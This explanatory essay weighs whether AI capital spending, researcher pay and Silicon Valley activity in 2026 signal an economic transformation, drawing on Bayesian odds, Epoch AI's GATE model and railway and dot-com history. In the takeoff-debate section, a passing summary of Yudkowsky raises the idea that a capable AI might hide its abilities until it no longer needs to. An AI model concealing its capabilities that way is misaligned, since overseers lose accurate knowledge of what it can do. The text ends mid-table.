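# Do AI investment, researcher pay and Silicon Valley activity already look like the start of a technological boom?

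## What is being asked, and what counts as a sign

A technological boom is a period in which investors, companies and skilled workers move quickly into a new technology because they expect to profit from it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is in such a boom in 2026. Some informed people expect AI to lift economic growth far above anything on record, some expect a big and profitable industry that leaves growth roughly where it was, and some expect heavy losses. Official growth statistics would show who was right only after the fact. Investors and employers commit money earlier, based on what they expect, so their behaviour may offer some evidence of what is coming. People who debate the question usually point to how much companies spend on computing equipment, how much the researchers who build AI systems are paid, and how much activity there is in Silicon Valley, the technology district south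 of San Francisco.

People were already discussing these signs a decade ago. On an internet forum, one commenter worried that Silicon Valley companies might be starting an arms race in deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. The commenter added that if experts in deep learning could really expect seven-figure salaries, many computer science students would soon take it up. The discussion probably took place in June 2015, because it was about an incident that the contest organisers at ImageNet (2015) described in a notice of 2 June. A team at the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to send at least 200 entries to an image-recognition test server that allowed two a week.

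The salary claim had been in print for over a year by then. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) reported that Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, had compared the pay of deep-learning experts to that of some first-year NFL quarterbacks. Google had just paid a reported $400 million or more for DeepMind, a London startup with about 50 staff and no product. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of the field, estimated that there were only about 50 deep-learning experts worldwide and that a dozen of them worked at DeepMind. If Google was buying only their expertise, it paid more than $30 million per expert. In May 2014, *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014), a news report on Baidu's hiring of the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng, already used the phrase "Silicon Valley's latest arms race".

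The sums were tiny by present standards. Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on its Silicon Valley laboratory, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did not exist in 2014. By autumn 2026 it had signed commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, over a longer period than Baidu's five years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

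The 2014 article on Google argued that large companies would hardly spend so heavily on talent unless they believed AI would give them a powerful edge. The spending is good evidence that they believed this, but how far we should trust their belief depends on how much they knew. A powerful edge over competitors is also much less than a change in the growth rate of the world economy. The hiring race turned out to be real and produced a large industry, but anyone who took the salaries of 2014 as a sign that an economic transformation was about to begin was at least a decade early.

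### Three outcomes, and a bubble in any of them

In a *transformation*, AI raises economic growth far above its historical range, a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and much faster. In an *ordinary boom*, AI becomes a large and profitable technology, as the personal computer and the internet did, but growth stays near its historical range. In a *disappointment*, AI earns too little to repay its investors.

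These definitions are based on economic effect. Holden Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* focuses instead on capability, specifically AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The two usually go together, but such AI could exist for some time before its effects appeared in growth statistics. AI might also raise growth enormously while competition among its sellers wiped out their profits, so that customers gained and shareholders lost. That case seems to fall under two headings, but the classification depends on growth, so it counts as transformation.

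In a *bubble*, prices stand above what later returns justify. A bubble can accompany any of the three outcomes. In a transformation, investors may still pay too much for companies that fail to keep the gains. In an ordinary boom, they may be right about the technology but wrong about the timing or which companies would succeed. In a disappointment, a bubble is almost inevitable, unless companies paid for the failure out of other profits and their shares never rose because of it. Evidence that AI shares are overpriced is therefore useful for judging likely returns to shareholders, but much less useful for judging growth.

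Anthropic's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 shows how far share prices can move in two weeks without anyone learning whether AI will transform the economy. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put its first-day value at about $2 trillion and described investors who doubted that returns would ever justify the industry's spending. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reported that the shares opened 34% above the offer price, later fell below it, and stood 45% above it by early December.

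The leading AI systems of late 2026 write software, operate ordinary computer programs and solve very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on one set of such problems (*GPT-6 Astra*). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, was about $81 billion at the end of October (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*), and OpenAI's was $50 billion a month later (Hindustan Times). The comparison is rough, because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026) and because earlier figures for OpenAI were found to be far too high (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than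 previously reported*, 2026).

Sales on that scale rule out the simplest disappointment, that nobody wants the product. There could still be a costlier one if customers buy a great deal but pay less than the machines cost. The sales also do little to distinguish a transformation from an ordinary boom, since both would begin with customers paying.

### Why spending, pay and place might be signs

An observation counts as a *sign* here if it is more likely when a transformation is coming than when one is not. Even a large surge is not a sign if it would be equally likely either way.

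Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, in this case data centres, chips and power equipment. The biggest spenders are the *hyperscalers*, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Someone who expects demand for AI to explode has a reason to build before it does. Capex also helps to cause the boom it is supposed to signal, as researchers' pay does to a lesser degree. Karnofsky looks for quantities that drive AI forward and change regularly enough to extrapolate, such as the size and cost of AI models. He compares the method to watching water heat. At 150° Fahrenheit there are no bubbles, but someone who knows that water boils at 212° and that the temperature is rising can predict them. For AI, nobody knows what level would mark the start of a boom, or whether spending is the right quantity to measure.

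Pay should rise when employers think that a few people can make a very valuable difference. The relevant measure is total compensation, meaning salary, bonus and equity, with the equity valued at a stated date. But pay depends on supply as much as on demand. With about 50 experts in the world, a few companies bidding at once could push salaries very high even if none of them expected more than a better search engine. High salaries can then increase the supply of experts. Bengio, who stayed at his university, planned in 2014 to raise the number of his graduate students from four to 15, and the forum commenter expected the salaries to attract students to the field. Pay can therefore fall while demand for the technology is still growing, because more people have learned the skills.

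Silicon Valley activity is the hardest of these signs to interpret. New technologies tend to gather where specialists and investors already are, so a surge of companies, funding and jobs in the Valley would fit a coming transformation, but it would fit an ordinary boom equally well. The measurement also depends on whether we count by workplace or by ownership. Baidu, a Chinese company, opened a laboratory in Sunnyvale, in the Valley, while DeepMind's researchers worked in London and a Valley company came to own DeepMind. A count by workplace would include only Baidu's laboratory, while a count by ownership would include only DeepMind.

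### Levels, growth rates and shares

A claim that AI spending is "unusually high" can refer to its level in dollars, its growth rate, or its share of the economy. *As Silicon Valley fights for talent, universities struggle to hold on*, a magazine article from about 2016, reports that technology companies had spent some $8.5 billion on AI deals the year before, about four times the figure for 2010. That level was striking for a field that had until recently been mostly academic, and the growth rate, about 32% a year over five years, was high by almost any standard. As a share of an American economy of roughly $18 trillion, the deals came to about one-twentieth of 1%, and even that overstates their economic weight, because a takeover transfers ownership and does not in itself produce anything.

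How much weight each measure deserves depends on how early one is trying to detect a boom. Something can be growing fast while its level is still small. Karnofsky gives the example of January 2020, when there were few cases of COVID-19 and no general sense of emergency, but case numbers were growing exponentially, and some people correctly extrapolated to full hospitals and closed schools. Growth rates can mislead, however, because small things often grow fast for a while and then stop. Shares are the natural measure for comparing booms a century apart, since economies and price levels have both grown in between, but they react slowly. In 2014, paying fifty experts a million dollars each would have cost $50 million a year, too little to show up in any national wage statistic.

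A sector that already makes up a large share of the economy, however, cannot keep growing much faster than the economy for long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI spending is 2% of national output and grows by 50% a year while output grows by 5%. In the eleventh year, AI spending would exceed total output. Well before then, either spending growth must slow or the economy must start to grow much faster, which is what transformation means. We can't tell from the arithmetic which will happen, but the question is more urgent for a large sector than for a small one growing at the same rate.

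Two mistakes are common with all of these measures, and a sceptic in the 2015 discussion caught both. The first is to confuse a field's annual spending with its cumulative spending. Another participant had passed on a remark attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that companies had invested more in AI in five years than all the world's governments had since the 1950s. The sceptic doubted it and pointed out that a company that hires half of a field's researchers takes on half of the field's annual costs, which is far less than everything the field has spent over fifty years. The second mistake is to count relabelled work as growth. Once AI is fashionable, every company that uses a routine statistical method has a reason to call itself an AI company, and the measured sector grows without anyone doing anything new. Concentration figures need similar care, because Silicon Valley's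 share of American AI activity can fall while AI's share of Silicon Valley's economy rises.

### How much a sign should change one's mind

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. It converts odds held before the observation into odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

This example compares two hypotheses, transformation and ordinary boom, and leaves disappointment aside for now. All the numbers that follow are invented to show the method. Suppose the probability of transformation starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9 against an ordinary boom. Suppose also that a surge in capex has a probability of 0.9 if a transformation is coming and 0.6 if an ordinary boom is. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Seeing the surge changes the odds to 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which raises the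 probability of transformation to about 14%.

That change is small because of the 0.6, even though a transformation would make the spending very probable. The calculation depends as much on how often ordinary booms produce such spending as on how likely a transformation is to produce it. People who point to the spending tend to stress the latter.

The absence of the surge would have been stronger evidence than its presence. Its probability is 0.1 under transformation and 0.4 under ordinary boom, a ratio of one quarter, so it would have cut the probability of transformation from 10% to under 3%. On these numbers, heavy spending is close to a requirement for transformation but only mild evidence of it. Even this assumes that a transformation would be visible in advance, and Karnofsky is not confident that transformative AI will feel as though it is on the way long before it arrives. If that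 doubt lowers the probability of a surge under transformation from 0.9 to 0.7, a surge raises the probability of transformation only to between 11% and 12%, and its absence lowers it to about 8%.

Capex looks like an even weaker sign once we again consider disappointment as a possible outcome. A large disappointment begins, by definition, with a large investment. High spending comes early in all three outcomes, and revenue that later fails to catch up would distinguish a disappointment.

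### One cause behind several signs

Suppose capex, researcher pay and activity in Silicon Valley all surge, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the three signs are independent, their combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. The odds become 3.4 to 9, and the probability of transformation rises to about 27%. Independence here means that if we already knew whether a transformation or an ordinary boom was coming, learning that one sign had appeared would not help us predict the others.

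That condition very probably fails. When investors become optimistic about AI, companies can raise money cheaply and use it to build data centres. They can also use it, or their own expensive shares, to outbid one another for researchers. Much of the funding goes to startups in Silicon Valley, which spend it on hiring and office leases. If optimism produces all three surges in this way, whichever outcome is coming, an observer who has seen one already expects the other two. The ratios for those two are then close to 1, and the probability stays near 14%. In an intermediate case, where each further sign, given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.95 under a transformation and 0.90 under an ordinary boom, all three together give about 16%.

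Part of the dependence comes from accounting. Total compensation includes equity, so when Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price, the paper value of its employees' shares rose too, although no employer had reassessed what a researcher was worth. Some of the money invested in AI companies can also return to the investors as sales. Google was among the suppliers that put $26 billion into Anthropic in a private sale of shares, according to The Korea Times, and Anthropic has committed to buying computing from Google. Treating the investment and the purchase as separate signs of confidence counts some of the same confidence twice.

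Investors' optimism may still reflect real knowledge of what the systems can do, and in that case it should be given its ratio of 1.5, but only once. Further evidence has to come from signs that could change independently of investors' mood. A test of this kind was beginning in the last weeks of 2026. Investors had grown more sceptical of AI companies, and OpenAI had cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it was seeking, Hindustan Times reported. If companies keep building and bidding for researchers after outside money becomes harder to raise, investors' enthusiasm can't fully explain it. But full order books could, and companies would also have those in an ordinary boom.

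## Theory: how much investment should come before a boom

Companies pay for data centres years before they know how many customers will use them, so the decision to build depends on a forecast. It is hard to say how much more a company should build if it expects demand to explode. Economists who have modelled the question arrive at enormous amounts of investment, while some of the people most convinced that a transformation is coming doubt that much spending has to come first.

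### Why the spending comes first

An investor compares the return she expects from a project with the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre costs $10 billion. Its future earnings, discounted at the cost of capital, are worth $9 billion if demand for AI grows at an ordinary pace and $30 billion if demand explodes. An investor who is sure of ordinary growth will not build. But if she thinks demand will explode with probability *p*, she values the project at 9(1 − *p*) + 30*p* billion dollars, which exceeds the cost if *p* is above about 5%.

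She may therefore build even if she thinks an explosion is very unlikely. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from spending, because an investor who puts the chance of an explosion at 6% and one who puts it at 60% would both approve this project. The more confident investor would also approve many worse projects, so total spending gives some information about beliefs, but only to someone who knows what the available projects would earn with and without an explosion.

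Because construction takes time, companies have to start spending before demand arrives. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and that computing hardware depreciates by around 30% a year. At that rate, a chip bought five years too early loses about five-sixths of its value before it is needed. A company that expects demand to surge in 2031 should therefore secure land, power and buildings well ahead, but buy most of its chips late. Large chip purchases suggest that buyers already see demand or expect it within a year or two.

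Fear of arriving late can make companies spend more than they jointly expect to earn. Suppose two companies can each pay $10 billion to enter a new market worth $15 billion in total. If both enter, they split the market and each loses $2.5 billion. If only one enters, it makes $5 billion, and its rival loses $5 billion of existing business as customers switch. Each company does better by entering whatever the other does, because entering cuts its loss from $5 billion to $2.5 billion if the rival enters and earns it $5 billion if the rival stays out. So both enter and lose money, although they would have been better off if neither had. The figures are again invented, but companies with large profits to defend could well be in this position. Their spending would then show that they think AI could take their customers, which could also happen in an ordinary boom.

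Economists who study *news shocks* ask a more general version of the question: what happens today when people learn that productivity will rise later? In the simplest models, investment falls, because people who learn that they will be richer want to consume more and work less straight away, while machines are not yet any more productive. Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier argued in 2006 that American data showed the opposite. Movements in share prices that were unconnected with current productivity tended to precede rises in productivity some years later, and consumption, investment and hours worked all rose in the meantime. Robert Barsky and Eric Sims, who identified the news by a different statistical method, found in 2011 that consumption rose at once but investment and hours at first fell. Economists cannot observe news directly, so both teams had to infer it from share prices, productivity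 and other data, and the results depend heavily on the method used.

This dispute matters less for data centres than for total investment. Good news about AI should raise spending on AI equipment, but may reduce spending on factories and houses, so the composition of investment is a better sign of a coming boom than its total. Beaudry and Portier also showed in 2004 how over-optimistic forecasts can produce a boom and then a slump.

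### How GATE arrives at a level

These arguments give only a direction, but the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model also gives an amount. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, released it in March 2025.

The model first converts money into *effective compute*, the computation available to AI systems, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The stock of effective compute grows through hardware purchases and through research that improves chips or software, and it shrinks as hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better chip designs help only when someone buys the new chips.

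Effective compute then determines how much work AI can do. Below a threshold, more compute automates nothing new. Above it, the share of tasks that AI can perform rises with the logarithm of compute:

share automated = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × log(*C* ÷ threshold) ÷ log(*T* ÷ threshold)

Here *f*₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, *C* is the compute behind the most capable system, including any extra computation it uses while running, and *T* is the compute needed to automate everything. Each tenfold increase in compute between the threshold and *T* automates the same additional share of tasks.

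The last step turns automation into output. Tasks in GATE are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that still need people limit total output, which economists call a Baumol effect. On the default settings, if AI supplied unlimited labour for a share *f* of all tasks, while workers did not move between tasks and the stock of buildings and machines did not change, output would be multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). Automating a third of tasks would raise output by half, and automating nine-tenths would raise it tenfold. Partial automation would therefore raise output substantially, but most of the gain would come from automating the last tasks.

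Each year a *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who acts for the whole world, divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the available compute between training new systems and running existing ones. The planner aims to maximise the well-being of a typical household over time. Well-being next year counts for about 5% less than well-being now, and an extra dollar counts for less as the household grows richer. With the default value for this effect, a household with ten times the consumption gains only about 4% as much from an extra dollar, which gives the planner a strong reason not to sacrifice consumption today for the sake of a much richer future.

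The planner makes the sacrifice anyway. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They attribute this mainly to the potential gain. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that, so even huge investments can be worthwhile if they bring automation forward. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), said that investment in compute alone could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, and that this spending comes before AI creates much value.

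Actual spending is far lower. Goldman Sachs's baseline estimate for AI capital expenditure is $765 billion in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The estimate starts from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and adds the buildings, power and other infrastructure that the chips would need. The 2026 figure is about 0.7% of the $110 trillion that GATE uses for world output, and about one thirty-third of the investment that the planner chooses for 2025. GATE's total also includes research, but differences in definition could not explain a gap this large.

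### Do investors disbelieve, or does the model leave things out?

Investors might be spending so little by GATE's standard because they do not expect a transformation, or they might expect one but face obstacles that the model's planner does not. Potlogea and Ho added some of these obstacles to the model, but the added obstacles are milder than the real ones, so their results show less than they appear to.

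In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight, so it knows that full automation is possible and how much compute it requires. Potlogea and Ho replaced this with a planner who gives a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can do all of them. They also added an "R&D wedge", which makes the planner undervalue research by a factor of ten. Together, the two changes lowered AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. This planner is still extremely optimistic by the standards of real investors. It gives even odds to the complete automation of human work, and by the arithmetic above, its bad case could still raise world output by more than 40%. The exercise does not include an investor who thinks AI will most likely have about as much economic effect as the internet did.

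The planner also learns nothing by waiting, because it can find out whether automation stops at 30% only by training a system large enough to reach that point. A single company can wait and learn from what its competitors build. This gives real investors a reason to delay that the planner lacks, although the fear of losing customers to those competitors pushes them to invest sooner.

The R&D wedge has a similar limitation. It represents companies' inability to keep all the benefits of their discoveries, and on its own it barely changed investment in 2025. Potlogea and Ho took this as a hint that incomplete capture of the benefits is not the whole explanation. But in the formal description by Erdil and colleagues, the wedge reduces only the perceived returns to research on chips and software. The planner still counts every benefit to households when it decides how many chips to buy, whereas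 a company counts only what its customers will pay, which competition can push down close to cost. So we can infer little from the result about how much incomplete capture holds back spending on data centres.

GATE does account for the extra cost of building quickly. With an illustrative adjustment period of one year for compute, the model's default cost curve implies that adding 10% to the world's computing stock in a year costs about 16% more than the normal price. Doubling the stock costs 3.75 times the normal price for each unit added, and tripling it costs ten times. But the model has no construction delay, so a planner who pays enough gets the capacity in the same year. In reality, a new chip factory can't be built and opened within a month at any price. The steep costs in the model discourage a sudden surge in spending, but they also give a planner who foresees a large need a reason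 to start early and spread the work over several years. The $25 trillion includes the extra cost of building quickly, so it would buy much less capacity than the figure suggests.

Financing is also an obstacle. The world saves around 27% of its output, according to the figure Erdil and colleagues use, so an AI programme costing 24% of output would take nearly all of that saving unless households consumed less. The planner can order households to consume less, but companies in a market would have to outbid other borrowers, which would push up real interest rates.

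A rough calculation shows why we can't infer what investors believe from the gap. Suppose full automation would be worth $50 trillion a year and is ten years away. At a discount rate of 5%, bringing it forward by one year would be worth about $30 trillion today. Investors who gave it a 10% probability and expected to keep 10% of the benefits would pay up to $300 billion for this. Investors who gave it a 50% probability and expected to keep 2% would pay the same amount. We observe only their spending, which depends on the probability multiplied by the share they expect to keep.

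Shortages might help show whether disbelief or physical limits are holding investment back. If buyers wanted to build much more but could not, chips and electrical equipment would be scarce and expensive, whereas if buyers doubted that demand would come, suppliers would have spare capacity. This test is imperfect because suppliers may doubt the boom too. A chipmaker that does will not build new factories, and the resulting shortage will look like a physical limit to its customers.

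Potlogea and Ho list other possible reasons for the gap, including future regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism. They could not identify the main reason, but they concluded that the results were at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That is a judgement about what would be best for the world, not an estimate of how much companies would spend if they expected a transformation.

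A real transformation might not produce investment of 24% of world output, so the shortfall should not count as a missing sign. Epoch AI's guide to the model describes its outputs as conditional forecasts, calls the quantities much less reliable than the general dynamics, and warns that the solving procedure can produce errors. The default run also had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. Some omissions lower the model's estimates instead, since GATE leaves out any effect of AI on scientific progress outside AI. The gap does mean that at least one of three things is false: investors as a group confidently expect full automation soon, they expect to keep much of the gain, and they can build as fast as they like.

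### Must anything visible come first?

In GATE, automation arrives gradually and the planner foresees it. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, have debated whether automation would really happen this way. Scott Alexander summarised their debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, where "takeoff" means the period in which AI's effects grow from modest to overwhelming.

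Christiano expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first single year in which it doubles. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling roughly every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If he is right, there will be a period of obviously rapid growth before anything more extreme happens.

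His main reason is that people who can build a remarkable machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and it would already have been very useful. Developers work hard to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve fairly steadily. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Systems that are mediocre at improving themselves will come before systems that are great at it, and they will already speed up AI development.

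Yudkowsky expects growth to stay close to its trend until an abrupt change, which he thinks would probably kill everyone. One of his reasons is that useful systems may add little to output, since governments can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology works. A capable system might even hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. He also doubts that the underlying progress is gradual. A nuclear weapon either works or does not, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane was not a larger version of one that almost flew. His favourite example is the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a change in brain size comparable to earlier ones led to language, mathematics and spacecraft.

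Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology, so a small change could improve those abilities greatly. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it sets one up, but a company that cared about profit would have done so earlier. AI developers do care about useful abilities, so Christiano expects them to have made the easy improvements already. Yudkowsky answers that generality may not develop gradually, so a system with most of the ingredients of human intelligence might still have only a small part of its economic effect.

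Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales since then show that weaker systems can make a lot of money before any takeoff, which supports Christiano on that point. The sales do not test his claim about doubling times or refute Yudkowsky, because useful products could be on sale for years before an abrupt takeoff.

Investors might see an abrupt change coming even if output gave no warning. Regulators who keep self-driving cars off the roads prevent them from adding to transport output, but don't stop anyone from building data centres. For spending to stay low as well, investors would have to be surprised, or be unable to profit from what they foresaw. Christiano, the gradualist in this debate, takes that possibility seriously and gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one-third. In the online discussion that followed, he wrote that a fast takeoff would most likely come while investment in AI research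 was still no more than about 1%, so AI companies would make up only about 1% of the economy when it began. One per cent of world output is about $1.1 trillion. Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI capital spending in 2026 is below that, though Christiano had a different quantity in mind. On his account, the economy could look much as it does now just before a sudden change.

Both men could be partly right if AI progress resembles Karnofsky's heating water, where the heat goes in steadily but the visible change is sudden. Karnofsky points out that computers beat the best human chess players long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats, so AI progress does not follow the order in which children learn. If AI instead matched the abilities of insects, then mice, then monkeys, it might not equal a ten-year-old until just before it equalled a scientist. In GATE, too, compute automates nothing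 new until it reaches the threshold. An approaching boom would then be visible in spending on compute before it was visible in output, provided that AI progress depends mainly on compute.

The table shows what these arguments predict. Lead times are measured back from the point where growth clearly leaves its historical range, except in the last row. They are rough inferences, and if Yudkowsky is right, any of them could be zero.

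| Sign | Predicted direction before a transformation | Likely lead time | Does an ordinary boom predict it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending | Up | One to three years for most chips and buildings; longer if companies race or invest to speed up progress | Yes |
| Investment outside AI | Flat or down as AI takes a larger share | About the same as AI capital spending | Yes, but less strongly |
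| Sales of AI services | Up, if weaker systems are useful | Several years | Yes |
| Pay of AI researchers | Up, because few people have the skills | Possibly more than a decade | Yes |
| Activity in Silicon Valley | Up, because companies gather near specialists and investors | Several years | Yes |
| Real interest rates | Up, if savers and lenders also expect much faster growth | Years, possibly decades | Only weakly |
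| Growth of world output | Up to about 19% a year on Christiano's view; close to trend on Yudkowsky's | A few years before output first doubles within a single year, or none | No |

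## History: what earlier technology booms looked like at the time

In the GATE model, the planner would invest 24% of world output in AI in a single year, a far larger share of output than any technology boom on record has taken. The largest boom with good figures is Britain's railway building in the 1840s, which took about 7% of national output at its peak and left most of its investors poorer.

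### Two railway booms in one country

In 1844 Britain had about 2,100 miles of railway. Traffic was growing, the established companies were raising their dividends, and promoters rushed to propose new lines. According to Campbell and Turner's *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (2015), the promoters of an estimated 1,263 new railways were trying to meet Parliament's deadline of 30 November 1845. The paper also cites estimates that railway construction took 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gets 7.3% for 1847 by dividing £44 million of railway investment by a GDP of about £600 million.

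Share prices had peaked in 1845, two years before the spending did. Investors typically bought a share by paying a small deposit, perhaps £1 on a share of £20, and owed the rest whenever the company called for it, so money kept flowing into construction while prices fell. Odlyzko writes that shareholders later preferred finishing the lines for a small return to abandoning them for none. Because building can continue after investors lose confidence, it is weaker evidence of confidence than it looks, especially if the builders signed their contracts during the boom.

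By April 1850 railway shares had fallen 66% from their peak. Dividends fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850, when investors had hoped for 10%. Revenue per mile dropped from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. Yet the popular forecast of the railways' eventual size was quite good. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that supporters and opponents alike expected Britain to need 20,000 to 30,000 miles of line. The network reached about 20,000 miles, but only around 1920.

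The managers who overbuilt may have had good reasons. Campbell and Turner used old timetables to find the shortest route between every pair of stations, then removed each stretch of line in turn to see whether passengers had an alternative. Passengers had no alternative for 67% of the stretches in 1843, but for only 29% by 1850. The companies that expanded most were those that would have faced the most competition if they hadn't expanded. Their position was much like that of the two companies in the earlier example of market entry. The sample of companies is small, but this is a real case in which fear of rivals drove a very large investment boom.

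A decade earlier, a speculative boom in railways had paid off. Investors in the mid-1830s put in about £70 million. Share prices collapsed early, but the lines opened, filled with traffic and earned more than government bonds. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) presents this boom as a counterexample to the view that investment manias always end badly. Its success also helped to cause the disaster that followed, because investors in 1845 remembered that those who held on in the 1830s had done well.

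Railways took longer to affect productivity across the economy. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam power, including railways, added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870. The first modern passenger railway opened in 1830, so the largest effect came 20 to 40 years later.

### American railroads and the figure of 6%

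People who compare AI with railways more often use the American ones, and they usually say railway spending peaked at 6% of GDP. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky used that figure in a comparison reported by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, dates the 6% peak to 1870, while Melius Research, an investment research firm, puts it in the 1880s, according to Aigazine. Since the same percentage is given for dates a decade or more apart, people are probably repeating it more often than measuring it. A figure of about 20% also circulates. On an online forum, the commenter tripletao asked whether anyone had found its source, having found only a study that gives 4.31% for 1848 to 1854. That percentage seems to measure how much railroads added to GDP, not how much companies spent on them.

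*Long-Term Trends* (Ulmer, 1954) estimates that gross investment by American railroads averaged $520 million a year between 1876 and 1886, in 1929 prices. American output in those years was very roughly $20 billion in the same prices, so railroad investment was a little under 3% of output. Investment rose and fell sharply and could have reached 6% in a single year, but the average over a whole cycle was much lower.

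How the size of a boom is defined matters just as much. In a chart by Vanguard, the investment company, railroad investment peaks at only about 1.3 percentage points. The chart's lines for different booms start from zero, so they appear to show how far investment rose after each boom began, while the 6% is a level. Measured by that rise, railroads, telecoms and AI look almost alike.

Ulmer's figures also show how far ahead of demand the railroads built. In 1882 they had $15 of track, buildings and equipment for every dollar of annual output, but by 1917 they had only $3.70. A railway must lay its whole line before it can run the first train, and many builders borrowed heavily to lay track through empty country in the hope that towns would follow. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) recounts that when the companies tried to sell more bonds than investors wanted, many went bankrupt and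 brought down a major bank, and the panic of 1873 followed. The depression after the panic lasted until 1879.

Patient investors did better. Global Financial Data's *The Growth of Railroads in the United States* puts the return on American transport shares, with dividends, at 8.3% a year between 1830 and 2023. But that figure is little guide to what someone who bought in 1872 earned.

Economists disagree widely about how much the United States gained from railroads. Robert Fogel estimated that they contributed at most 5% of national output in 1890, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*. A later study, which ITIF (2020) summarised, looked at how counties' manufacturing changed when railroads gave them access to more markets, and concluded that GDP in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railroads. Even this larger estimate means that railroads raised output by a third over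 about 60 years, a modest gain of roughly half a percentage point a year, so American railroads were an ordinary boom on either estimate.

### Electricity, telecoms and the internet

The only available estimate of electrification's share of American GDP is 4% in the 1920s, which Aigazine attributes to Melius Research. This figure deserves little trust, because the same list gives a peak of around 3% for Cold War military spending, although American defence spending exceeded 10% of GDP in the early 1950s.

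Electricity raised productivity slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that they took about two more decades to reach half. At first, many factories used one large motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. Many small investors in electricity companies lost their savings when Samuel Insull's group of utility companies collapsed in 1932.

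Telecoms spending in the late 1990s was much smaller as a share of the economy. Slok (2026) puts telecoms and fibre at 1.2% of American GDP in 2000 in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, and Kedrosky puts telecoms at 1%. These figures cover only part of what companies spent on the internet boom. American business investment in computers, communications equipment and software exceeded 4% of GDP in 2000. AI investment can therefore look larger or smaller than the dot-com boom, depending on whether it is compared with the narrow figures or the broad one.

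Stella (2026), in *ECHO*, recounts that the Nasdaq share index rose more than fivefold between 1995 and March 2000, then lost about 78% by October 2002. It took 15 years to regain its peak. In 2002 telecoms companies were using only 2.7% of their fibre-optic lines. However, American productivity growth rose before the crash. Output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year for two decades, and from 1995 it grew by nearly 3% a year for about ten years. This faster growth came more than 20 years after the first microprocessor was introduced in 1971, but it began at the same time as the investment boom.

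| Boom | Peak share of GDP | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 6.7% | Railway construction, in Campbell and Turner |
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% | Railway capital investment, in Odlyzko |
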